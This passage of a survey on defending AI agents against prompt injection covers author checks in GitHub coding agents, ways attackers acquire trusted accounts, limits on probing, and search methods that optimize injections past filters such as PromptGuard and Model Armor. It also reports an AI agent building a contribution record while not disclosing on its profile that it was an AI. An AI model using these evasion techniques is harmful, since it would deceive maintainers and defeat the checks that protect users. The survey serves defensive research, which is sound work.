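The zero for the author check follows from the design, as Isbarov and colleagues point out. All nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list, so the agent never ran on them. No attacker in the test earned a place on the list, hijacked a listed account or got a malicious file merged in advance. The result confirms that the check works against outsiders who don't try to gain standing.

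The effect on harmless work is also hard to generalize from five tasks. A project whose pull requests come mostly from its own team would lose little automated review, while one that depends on outsiders could lose it for most of its contributions. The three simple measures alone would keep the service open to outsiders, but two attacks still worked against them. One persuaded the reviewer to approve flawed code, and the other ran up the owner's AI bill.

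These figures don't measure GitHub's integrity filtering, which removes individual items from what a running agent reads. The author check instead decided whether an agent should start. The documentation describes integrity filtering as acting on GitHub's replies to the agent's requests, so it might not cover a configuration file that the workflow has already copied to the agent's machine.

### Author checks in other coding agents

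Several other coding agents check a user's permissions, but mostly to decide who can start the agent. This is weaker protection than checking who wrote the text the agent reads. Even if only maintainers can start an agent, one of them may ask it to investigate a stranger's issue, and the agent will then read the stranger's text.

Only people with write access can start GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. Automations that start it in response to events ignore events from people without write access, unless the owner changes that setting. GitHub still lists hidden messages in issues assigned to the agent as a risk, so a stranger's issue presumably reaches the agent once a maintainer assigns it.

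The Cline workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested had no author check, so anyone could start the agent by mentioning it in a comment. In all five runs, an issue written as a routine request made the agent publish a list of the owner's private projects. The researchers suggest letting only owners and members start it. The *Claude Code Review* workflow for the router software OpenWrt already runs its agent only when an owner, member or collaborator asks for a review, but the code under review can still come from an outsider.

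Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude in GitHub workflows, by default requires the account that starts it to have write access. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes two ways around this requirement. In one mode, the action did not check that the account belonged to a human, so bots could get around the requirement. Separately, Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues had a setting that let anyone start the agent. Anthropic's documentation warned that the setting was risky, but many projects copied the example, including the setting.

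## How attackers acquire account age and a good record

An attacker can get an account that a filter trusts by waiting for a new account to age, earning a record with harmless work, buying an established account, or hijacking someone else's. Katyal's bot-detection study excluded bought, built-up and stolen accounts, so the evidence on these methods comes mainly from Twitter spam, markets in fake accounts and attacks on software projects. None of this evidence measures attacks on a prompt-injection filter.

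The table gives a defender a rough idea of what each route costs an attacker and what evidence it leaves.

| Route | Features it satisfies | Cost | Possible in bulk? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Age, low average activity | Often under a dollar, plus months or years | Yes, if planned ahead | Long silence after sign-up; many accounts opened together |
| Earning | Accepted work, standing on a project | From one small correction to more than a year's work | Increasingly, with AI agents | A public record of the work, sometimes unusually fast |
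| Buying | Whatever the seller has built up | From a few pounds to over $1,000 in known examples; little time | Yes, for common types of account | Possible change of device, language or interests |
| Hijacking | The owner's age, record and standing | No reliable price; limited time before someone notices | Yes for ordinary accounts, less so for one chosen maintainer | A break in the owner's habits |

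### Waiting

Some Twitter spammers have let accounts age before using them. El-Mawass and Alaboodi (2015), in *Hunting for Spammers*, noticed spam accounts that had stayed almost idle for a long time after sign-up. The idle period improved two features at once, by making the accounts older and lowering their average number of tweets per day. For example, if an account is idle for 360 days and then posts 20 tweets a day for 10 days, it has posted 200 tweets in 370 days, or about one every two days.

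To fix this, El-Mawass and Alaboodi computed the frequency from only the last 200 tweets, which gives 20 a day in this example. An injection attacker who uses an idle account for a single comment would produce no such burst.

El-Mawass and Alaboodi did not include account age among their classifier's final 14 features. They attribute this partly to idle accounts and partly to hijacked ones, but they didn't count either kind. Their labelled accounts came from a single Saudi football hashtag, so age may have been uninformative there for other reasons.

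An attacker can register accounts and wait for them to age at little expense. Many platforms check a new account by texting a code to a phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these checks in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price for the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. The global average was $0.10 for X and $0.11 for LinkedIn. The published figures don't include GitHub.

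At the average American price, a thousand checks would cost $260, but some would fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If the first vendor charged for failures, a thousand working accounts would cost about $1,240, or $1.24 each. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

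The delay is a greater obstacle, and the platform may suspend some of the accounts before they are old enough to use. Accounts that one person opens in bulk may also resemble one another. *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015) describes detectors that use similarities in names and posts to find groups of accounts opened within a short period. A long silence is weaker evidence, since many people open an account to download software or follow a project and first post years later, when they find a bug.

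### Earning a record

Attackers can earn some kinds of standing with almost no work. Security researchers became contributors to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by getting a typo fix accepted. Because they were now contributors, GitHub ran automated jobs on their later pull requests without waiting for a maintainer's approval (Willison, 2024, *14th January 2024*).

The jobs ran on machines that the project supplied. According to SecurityWeek, such machines by default keep running between jobs, so an attacker who gets in can stay. The researchers used this access to take credentials and reported the problem. They suggested a setting that GitHub already offered, which requires approval for every outside collaborator, so that fixing a typo no longer exempts a contributor from approval.

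The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems, took far more patience. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the deception to late 2021. TechTarget reports that a GitHub account in the name of Jia Tan appeared that November, and that Jia Tan submitted a patch to XZ through a mailing list in April 2022. Another user, Jigar Kumar, who may have been an accomplice or the same person, pressed the maintainers to accept the patch and then to add a second maintainer. By early January 2023, Jia Tan could merge code into the project without anyone else's approval.

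The attack became public on 29 March 2024, more than two years after the account appeared, but the account had gained its authority after about 14 months. GitHub's integrity filtering would normally count someone with that authority as "approved". The attacker, perhaps with help, pressured the person who had to grant it. Using a second account to apply pressure takes little extra effort.

Jia Tan's early record was also less harmless than it looked. In November 2021, the account submitted a change to another project, libarchive, that appeared to edit an error message but replaced some code with a less safe version. A filter that counts accepted contributions would count such a change in the account's favour if the maintainers merged it.

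AI agents could make such records much easier to produce. A GitHub account called Kai Gritun appeared on 1 February 2026. *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, an article by Gooding for the security company Socket, reports that the agent behind the account opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks. Maintainers merged several into well-known projects, including the JavaScript developer tools Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn.

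The agent disclosed that it was an AI in its emails but not on its GitHub profile. It emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent cited at least six merged pull requests on another project, OpenClaw, and offered to contribute to important projects. It was using its record to persuade people, who can grant more standing than a filter can.

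Nobody has shown that Kai Gritun did anything malicious. Socket, which sells protection against this kind of attack, warns that an attacker could use the same method. The case shows that an agent can quickly get real work accepted by several projects, but not how many of the 103 pull requests maintainers accepted or whether an agent could gain the kind of authority that Jia Tan had.

The speed was also conspicuous, because few developers contribute to 95 repositories in their first two weeks. A filter that combined the account's age with its activity could have flagged it. An attacker could slow the agent down or spread the work over several accounts, but that would take more time or require maintaining more accounts. Maintainers' attention limits the attacker more firmly, because someone has to review each contribution before merging it.

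### Buying an account and what a low price does to age

An attacker facing a two-year age requirement can avoid the wait by buying an account that is already two years old. The University of Cambridge reports that smaller vendors resell existing accounts or build accounts up by hand. The prices it gives are for verifying new accounts, so they don't show what an old one costs.

DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a site that offers "high trust" Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Another site sells several grades of TikTok account, including new accounts, accounts that have passed China's identity check, and accounts with 1,000 followers. These are the sellers' claims, and the accounts might be worse than advertised.

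Merchants were already selling Twitter accounts by 2013, when Thomas and colleagues published a study that followed such merchants for ten months. According to Cresci and colleagues' summary, Thomas's team monitored prices, availability and fraud, then worked with Twitter on a classifier that led to the suspension of fraudulent accounts. Besides paying for an account, an attacker therefore risks losing it before using it.

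A search in October 2026 found no reliable price for an aged GitHub account. An older paper, *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013), cites a bid of $1,550 for a Twitter account with over 1,390 followers. It also lists websites that sold followers for between half a cent and five cents each, so 1,390 followers would have cost about $7 to $70. The bidder must have wanted something else, perhaps a real audience or a desirable name, so the bid is a poor guide to the price of age.

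The price matters because it affects how many attackers have old accounts. Suppose 60% of a project's harmless comments come from accounts at least three years old, but only 3% of injections do. Learning that a comment comes from an old account then divides the odds that it is an injection by 20. If old accounts become cheap and more attackers buy them, age loses its value as evidence:

| Share of injections from old accounts | Effect of an old account on the odds of an injection |
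|---|---|
| 3% | Divided by 20 |
| 30% | Halved |
| 60% | No change |
| 90% | Multiplied by 1.5 |

In the last row, an old account is slightly suspicious, because attackers use old accounts more often than ordinary contributors do. A filter trained on data from the first row would treat the account's age as strong evidence of innocence until the operator retrained it. How far attackers move down the table also depends on whether a successful injection is worth more to them than the account costs.

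A sale can be detectable when the new owner signs in from another device or writes about different subjects. But if the seller created the account to sell and barely used it, there may be no earlier habits to compare with the buyer's.

### Hijacking an account

A hijacked account's age, record and standing are all real, so a filter can detect only the change from the owner's habits to the attacker's.

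*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes COMPA, a system that measures such breaks. For each account with at least ten messages, COMPA builds a profile of the hours at which the user posts, the applications they use, their languages, their topics (judged by hashtags), the websites they link to and the people they address. On Facebook, the profile can also include whether they write to people in their local network.

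COMPA then gives each trait of a new message a score from 0 for normal to 1 for highly unusual. Suppose a user has written 12 messages in English and 9 in German, an average of 10.5 per language. Another message in English scores 0, because the user has written at least the average number of messages in English. German is below the average, so a message in German scores 1 minus the share of past messages in German, or 0.57. A message in Russian, which the user has never written, scores 1.

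Links, topics and people addressed need a different rule, because many messages have none. If the user has linked to a website before, a new link to it scores 0. If not, the score is the share of the user's past messages without a link. Someone who includes links in 10% of messages would therefore score 0.9 for linking to a new site, and someone who always includes links would score 0.

Finally, COMPA multiplies each score by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. On Twitter, the application had a weight of 3.3, compared with 0.88 for the hour and 0.58 for the language. A message from an unfamiliar application could add more to the total than an unfamiliar hour, language, topic and website together. These weights were learned from 5,236 messages, of which only 94 were malicious.

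COMPA's strengths are clearest with organizations that post in a consistent way. When attackers took over the Associated Press account in 2013 and posted false news of an explosion at the White House, they used Twitter's website instead of the agency's usual publishing software and included no link. The hour and the language were normal. COMPA flagged this message and those from three other well-known hijackings, but Egele and colleagues had set the threshold to catch these four cases, so the result is little evidence of how well COMPA would detect new ones.

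With that threshold, COMPA flagged none of the last 100 messages from 28 of the 78 popular accounts it was tested on. But it flagged 47 of the last 100 from The Guardian, probably because several people with different habits ran the account. People working on a GitHub project sometimes share an account too, and these accounts would be hard to profile for the same reason.

COMPA flagged 2,606 of 64,368 messages (4%) from randomly chosen Twitter users, a rate Egele and colleagues considered far too high for practical use. At that rate, a project that receives 1,000 harmless comments a month would have to examine about 40 of them and might find no hijacked accounts.

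For ordinary users, Egele and colleagues looked for groups of similar messages and treated the accounts as hijacked only if enough messages in a group broke their senders' habits. In a group of 30, the threshold was about two-thirds. When COMPA grouped Twitter messages by their text, it found 343,229 accounts that appeared hijacked, and they estimated that 3.6% of these were false alarms. The method suits spam campaigns, but an injection attacker who posts one comment from one hijacked account creates no group.

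### Patient attackers and honest changes of habit

An attacker who studies the owner's past messages can avoid a break in the account's usual pattern by posting at the same times, in the same language and about the same subjects. Egele and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that gathering the information for each victim takes considerable time and computing power. That argument has weakened since 2015, because a language model can summarize a person's public messages in seconds and write in a similar style. The platform still has an advantage in private data, such as internet addresses and browser details, which the attacker can't read from the public record.

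In 2013, the restaurant chain Chipotle posted 12 strange messages and pretended, as a publicity stunt, that someone had hijacked its account. COMPA didn't flag them because, apart from not mentioning other users, they matched the account's habits. This was correct, but an attacker who posted through the owner's usual software and kept the owner's habits would presumably also go unflagged, whatever the messages contained.

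Honest users change their habits too. They travel, learn languages, join new projects and try new applications. A developer who starts using an AI coding agent might suddenly post through unfamiliar software, at night and in a different style, so a system like COMPA could flag the developer for the trait it weights most heavily. If the operator responds by updating profiles quickly, an attacker can change the account's behaviour in small steps, each of which becomes part of the profile.

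A hijacked account can also contain both the attacker's activity and the owner's. Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers* that this makes hijacked accounts much harder to detect than fake ones, and note that platforms take time to flag them. The researchers therefore tried to predict which accounts would later become suspicious, using one week of login records from a service with hundreds of millions of users.

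Within the next 30 days, the service flagged 18.33% of the accounts the classifier had selected. These made up 50.62% of all the accounts flagged in that period, and the classifier's false positive rate was 0.49%. These figures imply that in a group of 100,000 accounts, the service would flag about 217. The classifier would select about 600, including 110 of the 217. That is too inaccurate for blocking people, but it could help an operator choose whom to ask for a second proof of identity before an attack happens.

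### An early ranking of features by difficulty

Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to rank Twitter features by how hard they were to fake. They defined a feature's robustness as the spammer's cost of evading it minus the profit from doing so:

*R* = *C* − *P*

To evade a feature, a spammer might have to buy followers, post extra tweets or follow particular accounts. For example, one common feature compared the number of accounts a user followed with the number of followers. A spammer who wanted to follow 2,000 accounts could buy enough followers to evade this feature for about $50, which was little compared with the likely profit.

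Their table rates 15 of 25 features low, six medium and four high, although their introduction counts 24 features, with 16 low, four medium and four high. They rated the number of tweets and the tweet rate low because spammers controlled both and could post automatically. They rated account age high, reasoning that nobody can change a sign-up date. The other three features rated high described an account's place in the network, such as whether its followers also followed one another, which spammers couldn't easily arrange among real users.

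Yang and colleagues based the ranking on reasoning about costs and said that measuring spammers' profits would take more research. They recognized that spammers might obtain old accounts but assumed this would be very expensive, citing the $1,550 bid. In their data, account age tied for first among 18 features on one measure of how well each feature separated spammers from other users, and ranked seventh or eighth on two others. El-Mawass and Alaboodi's results two years later suggest that age may not have remained as useful for telling them apart, though they studied a different group of spammers.

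AI agents affect the difficulty of gaming some features more than others. The last column below is a judgement based on the cases above, since nobody appears to have repeated the ranking with agents.

| Feature | Rating by Yang and colleagues | Likely effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number and rate of tweets | Low | Still easy to fake, with more natural posts |
| Accounts followed compared with followers | Medium | Little change, since followers were already for sale |
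| Account age | High | No faster to gain, but agents can keep waiting accounts active |
| Place in the network | High | Somewhat easier if agents can win real users' replies and follows |

The feature that has changed most is probably a record of accepted code, which the ranking doesn't include because Twitter has no equivalent. Building such a record used to require a programmer's time, so in 2013 it might reasonably have ranked near the top. Kai Gritun built part of one in its account's first two weeks. For a new account, age now takes longer to acquire than a record of accepted code. An attacker who plans ahead can have an agent do small, useful jobs while the account ages, which also avoids a period of inactivity that might have given the account away.

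## How attackers get round limits on frequency and repeated probing

An operator might track how often an account sends messages because a high volume can reveal bulk sending, such as the same injection posted on hundreds of projects. It can also reveal probing, in which an attacker sends version after version of a message to learn what the filter lets through.

Three account features are useful, each computed over a set period such as the past week. The rate is the average number of messages per day or hour. The burst is the largest number sent within a short interval. Similarity is how closely a new message resembles the account's earlier ones. Suppose an account sends 84 messages in a week, 60 of them in one hour on Tuesday. Its rate is 12 a day, which may look normal, but its burst is 60 an hour. If most of the 60 differ by only a few words, their similarity is also high, and someone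 may be testing the filter.

When a text filter wrongly blocks a harmless user's message, the user will often change a few words and try again, as an attacker would. A filter with many false positives will therefore make more ordinary users look as if they are probing.

### Remembering an account's queries

The main experiments on detecting probing come from image classification. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would see the same picture. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can make one by repeatedly changing the image a little, asking for a label, and using the answer to choose the next change. The search can take thousands of queries, many of them nearly identical.

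Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of the finished image. Their method is stateful, meaning that its response to a query also depends on a stored history. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers and is trained to give a rotated or brightened copy similar numbers. For each new query, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system flags the query and the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

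The study measured how many times the system would detect an attacker before the attacker produced one adversarial example. The attacker loses an account with each detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates which changes help from many nearby images | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Follows the boundary between two labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
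| First method, with each query disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

In the first two rows, the system made about one detection per 51 queries. It needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag anything, so this was almost as fast as its design allows. In the third row, the attacker used another neural network to alter each image so that it looked different to the detector but kept its label. This let the attacker send about 138 queries from each account.

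The defence stopped none of these attacks outright, so its strength depends on how much 97 accounts cost. If a phone-verified account costs about a dollar, the total is about $100.

An attacker with only one account could wait for the system to delete earlier queries. Chen and colleagues estimated what this would take, assuming the attacker knew when each detection was about to happen. If the system kept queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections would take 9,700 hours, or about 13 months. If it kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out the old ones by sending about 970,000 unrelated images. This would cost about $1,500 at the prices of the time, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended classifier, but it would take only nine hours at the 1,800 queries per minute that Google's image service then allowed. A history that expires after a fixed time is therefore better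 at slowing down an attacker who can afford the queries.

### Comparing queries from every account

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers have many accounts, so its system compares each query with recent queries from all accounts. The system computes short codes from parts of each image and keeps a small set of them as a fingerprint. Near-identical images share most of their codes, so the system rejects a query that shares too many with an earlier one. Closing accounts is unnecessary, because a rejected query gives the attacker no label to learn from.

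Blacklight detected most types of attack within two to six queries and reduced their success rate to zero. In the same tests, Chen and colleagues' system flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries. The comparison is a little unfair, because their system needs 50 earlier queries and clears its memory after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. It is designed to close the account when it detects an attack. Still, the low figure shows how little the system hinders an attacker who moves to another account.

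Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a weakness in both designs. An attacker can learn from a refusal that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Their attack uses refusals to estimate how different queries must be from each other, makes its queries just different enough, and replaces any that the system still refuses.

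The researchers added this step to six existing attacks and tested them on Blacklight and two other systems that reject queries. On every set of images or files, at least one of the six succeeded 99% or more of the time. Against Blacklight on small images, one attack's success rate rose from 0% to 99%, with an average of about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 for an undefended classifier. The extra queries would have cost less than a dollar for that attack and about $18 in the most expensive case.

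Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that such systems must accept more false positives to detect more attacks, and derives upper limits on how many attacks they can detect.

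Feng and colleagues didn't need the new step to beat Chen and colleagues' account-based system. They ran ordinary attacks and changed accounts after each ban, using between 2 and 21 accounts, down from 97 in the 2019 tests. Part of the fall comes from easier goals, since in the attack that needed only two accounts, the attacker could see the classifier's scores and accept any wrong label. But two newer attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label without seeing scores, as in the 2019 tests, needed only 19 and 21 accounts. Within four years, better search methods had cut the number of accounts needed to beat the same defence to about a fifth.

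*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer image defence. Feng and colleagues' attack succeeds against it only by adding a lot of noise to the picture, and the paper predicts that later attacks would have the same problem. Blacklight's designers also reported that their system withstood the countermeasures they tried, so people who want to break the newer defence need to test this prediction.

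### From images to text

The image results apply only partly to prompt injection. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, which forces the attacker to send similar queries. An injection can use any wording that works, so an attacker who fails with one wording can try a completely different one. An operator who looks only for near-copies may not connect the attempts.

Many attackers won't bother to reword their attempts. In Microsoft's email challenge, contestants often submitted the same text more than once. A similarity feature could have linked many of those attempts, at least until the contestants learned about it.

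Feng and colleagues ran a small test on a text classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. An attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on all 100 test reviews without a defence and on none when Blacklight compared the queries. A version of their adaptive attack succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight, but changed an average of 20% of the words. That many changes might spoil a film review, but an injection can still work after heavy rewording if its request is still clear to the AI system.

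*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that is updated while an attacker probes it. A small model rewrites each prompt before the main language model receives it. When the main model refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the small model to make refusals of similar prompts more likely. Against one attack method, a harmfulness measure based on the safety classifier Llama Guard fell from 0.67 with no defence to 0.40 with a fixed rewriter and 0.23 with one that kept learning.

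The updates apply to everyone, so opening a second account doesn't let an attacker start again. However, the system also learns from refusals that were mistakes. To limit the damage, Kaneko and colleagues keep retraining it on prompts known to be harmless. *From static to adaptive* (2025) takes a related approach, with a detector that stores signatures of past attacks to recognize them quickly. Both papers concern jailbreaks, and neither measures what an account's own history would add to a prompt-injection filter.

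### Trading accounts for time

A simple limit on frequency can't stop a patient attacker, but it does set a price. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 queries to find a wording that works, and an account that sends more than 50 a day attracts attention. The attacker needs

10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 account-days

and can divide them in any way. One account would take 200 days, and 20 accounts would take 10 days. In both cases, each account sends a steady 50 messages a day, so its rate and burst stay within the limit.

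The saving in time disappears if the operator discovers that the accounts belong together and makes them share one limit.

| Attacker's accounts | Queries allowed per day | Days for 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 20, with no known links | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20, which the operator has linked into four groups of five | 200 | 50 |
| 20, all linked | 50 | 200 |
| 200, with no known links | 10,000 | 1 |

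Linking even some of the accounts helps, since the attack in the third row takes five times as long as the one in the second. Lowering the limit to 25 a day also helps, because it doubles all the times in the table, but more ordinary users would reach the limit.

Many attackers need far fewer than 10,000 queries. Successful teams in Microsoft's challenge averaged 89 submissions before first beating the text classifier, and one account sending 50 queries a day could make that many in two days. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a jailbreak attack designed for a budget of 10 queries, which is too few for any usable daily limit to catch.

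Attackers can also have far more than 20 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts that other AI companies used to collect answers from Claude to train their own models. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. These networks weren't testing injections, but one of that size could send 10,000 test messages without using any account twice, and every account's rate, burst and similarity would look normal.

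Anthropic detected one of the campaigns while it was still running, so spreading the traffic didn't fully hide it. The networks also sent requests through other companies' cloud platforms, which presumably made it harder for any one company to see the whole pattern.

### Linking accounts

An operator can link accounts that share a payment card, a device or an internet address, or that send similar messages. Twenty accounts that share one card may count as one sender, so the attacker needs more cards, then more devices or convincing imitations of them, then different wording for each account. Rewording the messages has become easy because a language model can do it.

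Accounts that share an internet address or a payment card may belong to different people. A university may have thousands of students behind a few addresses, and a company may pay for 500 employees with one card. If the operator made those employees share a limit of 50 messages a day, each could send an average of one message every ten days. Shared payment is better used as a reason to compare the accounts' messages than as proof that one person controls them.

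In an indirect attack, the filter's operator may have little data for linking accounts, because details such as devices and internet addresses stay with the platform where the attacker posts. The attacker's probing may also be recorded separately from the attack. An attacker could sign up for the AI service, test injections in their own documents, and then post the successful one as a comment on a code-hosting site. The AI service would have a record of the tests, but only the hosting site would have a record of the account that posted the comment. The AI service could still compare the comment with messages it had recently blocked, as Blacklight does with images, and this might catch a near-copy whichever account sent it.

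### Why operators can't simply count people

Limits on each person, rather than each account, are hard to enforce because one party may control many accounts and pass for many people. These are called Sybil accounts, after Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack*, which showed that a network of computers cooperating without a central owner can't reliably tell how many separate parties its members represent.

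If nobody vouches for a network's members, two of them can prove they are separate only by doing something one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 100 times that computer's power can solve 100 puzzles at once and pass for 100 members. If the network tests members at different times, the attacker can reuse the same equipment for each test and support any number of identities.

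Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve this. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker who gets five fake members accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

A platform is in a stronger position because it is a central authority and can demand identity documents. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification could eliminate Sybil accounts, but only if the authority gives each person exactly one identity and cancels lost or stolen ones. This takes manual or in-person checks, which can be slow and expensive. Cheaper checks by email or phone have the weakness that Douceur described, because one person can pass them for one account after another.

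Recent studies of language models examine decomposition attacks on operators that have no way to link accounts. In these attacks, someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and combines the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for harmful groups of requests across separate conversations, and found that the attacks could often get past it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes monitoring all users' requests together to counter an attacker who can open any number of accounts and give each one part of the task.

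In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies in the hardest case, where attackers keep using new identities that nothing connects. Each policy could refuse at most 0.5% of unrelated background traffic and at most 1% of another set of requests. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a cap, including one that had an exact record of which operation each request belonged to. Sun and colleagues conclude that an operator needs reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

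Probing an injection filter should be somewhat easier to recognize than a task split into parts that can look unrelated, because different versions of one injection usually ask the AI system for the same thing, such as sending a file to a stranger. An operator could therefore compare what messages request as well as how they are worded. No published study appears to measure how well this works against an attacker who expects it.

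### Testing in private

Rate, burst and similarity features can record probing only if it passes through the operator's service. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect an attack prepared on another classifier and sent only when finished.

In their tests, images designed to fool one classifier also fooled a separately trained one 59.1% or 73.8% of the time, depending on the method, when any wrong label would do. When the attacker needed a particular wrong label, the rate was 18.8%. Both classifiers had been trained on the same images, which favoured the attacker. Training the second classifier on such attacks reduced the three rates to 16.4%, 14.4% and 1.0%, but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

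For prompt injection, the attacker may not need a substitute, because some filters are open source. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes one, PromptGuard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Models of this size can run on an ordinary laptop, where an attacker could test 10,000 messages within hours. The same search would take one account 200 days through a service with a limit of 50 messages a day. The attacker's account then sends a single message, so the service has no high rate, burst or earlier attempts to detect.

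An operator can make an attacker's private tests on a public filter less useful by retraining the filter on its own data or using a different threshold. A message that passes the public version may then be blocked, and the attacker may have to make some attempts on the real service, where the operator can record them. But an attacker who starts with messages that already pass the public version may need only a few attempts, which can look like an ordinary user rewording a message that the filter wrongly blocked.

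## How attackers adapt to filters that read the text

Attackers improve their messages in a loop, whether they test in private or on the real service. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into four steps: propose some messages, score how close each came to the goal, select the best, and use them to propose more. Suppose an attacker wants a company's AI assistant to delete a file. The filter gives a blunt command a score of 0.95 and blocks it. It also blocks a polite request, which scores 0.70. A draft that presents the deletion as a step in some other job scores 0.40 and gets through, but the assistant ignores it. The attacker keeps this third draft and tries to make it more persuasive.

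People can do all this by hand. A program can also do it by asking a language model for new versions of the best attempts so far, and it needs only the system's responses. Gradient methods need a copy of the model being attacked, because they use its internal calculations to work out which parts of a message to change.

### Passing the filter and steering the assistant

A successful message has to pass the filter and also steer the AI system, and changes that help with one can hurt the other. In the example, the assistant might have obeyed the blunt command if the filter had let it through. Abdelnabi and colleagues found the same conflict in Microsoft's email challenge, where detected emails made the assistant call its email tool substantially more often than undetected ones. About 29,000 distinct texts made the assistant call the tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences.

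A program can search for messages that meet both conditions. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, combined the two into one quantity to minimize:

total loss = α × steering loss + (1 − α) × detection loss

The steering loss is low when the agent is likely to take the attacker's action, and the detection loss is low when the filter is likely to pass the message. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each loss counts toward the total. The program added a string of characters, often gibberish, to each injection and repeatedly changed the string to reduce the total.

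Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which agents read emails, reviews and other outside material containing injections. Three of the defences were filters, and the rest changed the agent's input or retrained its model. With optimized injections, the attack success rate exceeded 50% against all eight. A text filter from the security company Protect AI caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of those optimized for one of the two agents and 10% of those optimized for the other.

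These attackers had copies of the agent and the defence, and the agents ran on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. With no defence, the Llama agent followed only 9% of the original injections, so the optimization must have made the messages better at steering the agent as well as harder to detect. An attacker who sees only a commercial service's replies might succeed much less often.

### Search and human testers against four filters

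Nasr and colleagues gave their search program less access but tested it on stronger models. The program had access to the AI system's output and the filter's decision and confidence score, but not to the internals of the model or the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight new messages at a time, based on earlier attempts and their feedback. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 10. The program could make up to 800 queries per test case.

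The 80 test cases came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and travel tasks with tools such as calendars and Slack. Three of the filters, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small text classifiers. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. In the table, the agent runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the last column, and the fixed attack is a template from the benchmark.

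| Filter | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

On Gemini, the filters added at most 33 queries to the median successful search, so even a limit of 50 messages a day would have let a typical one finish within a day. (The medians leave out searches that failed.)

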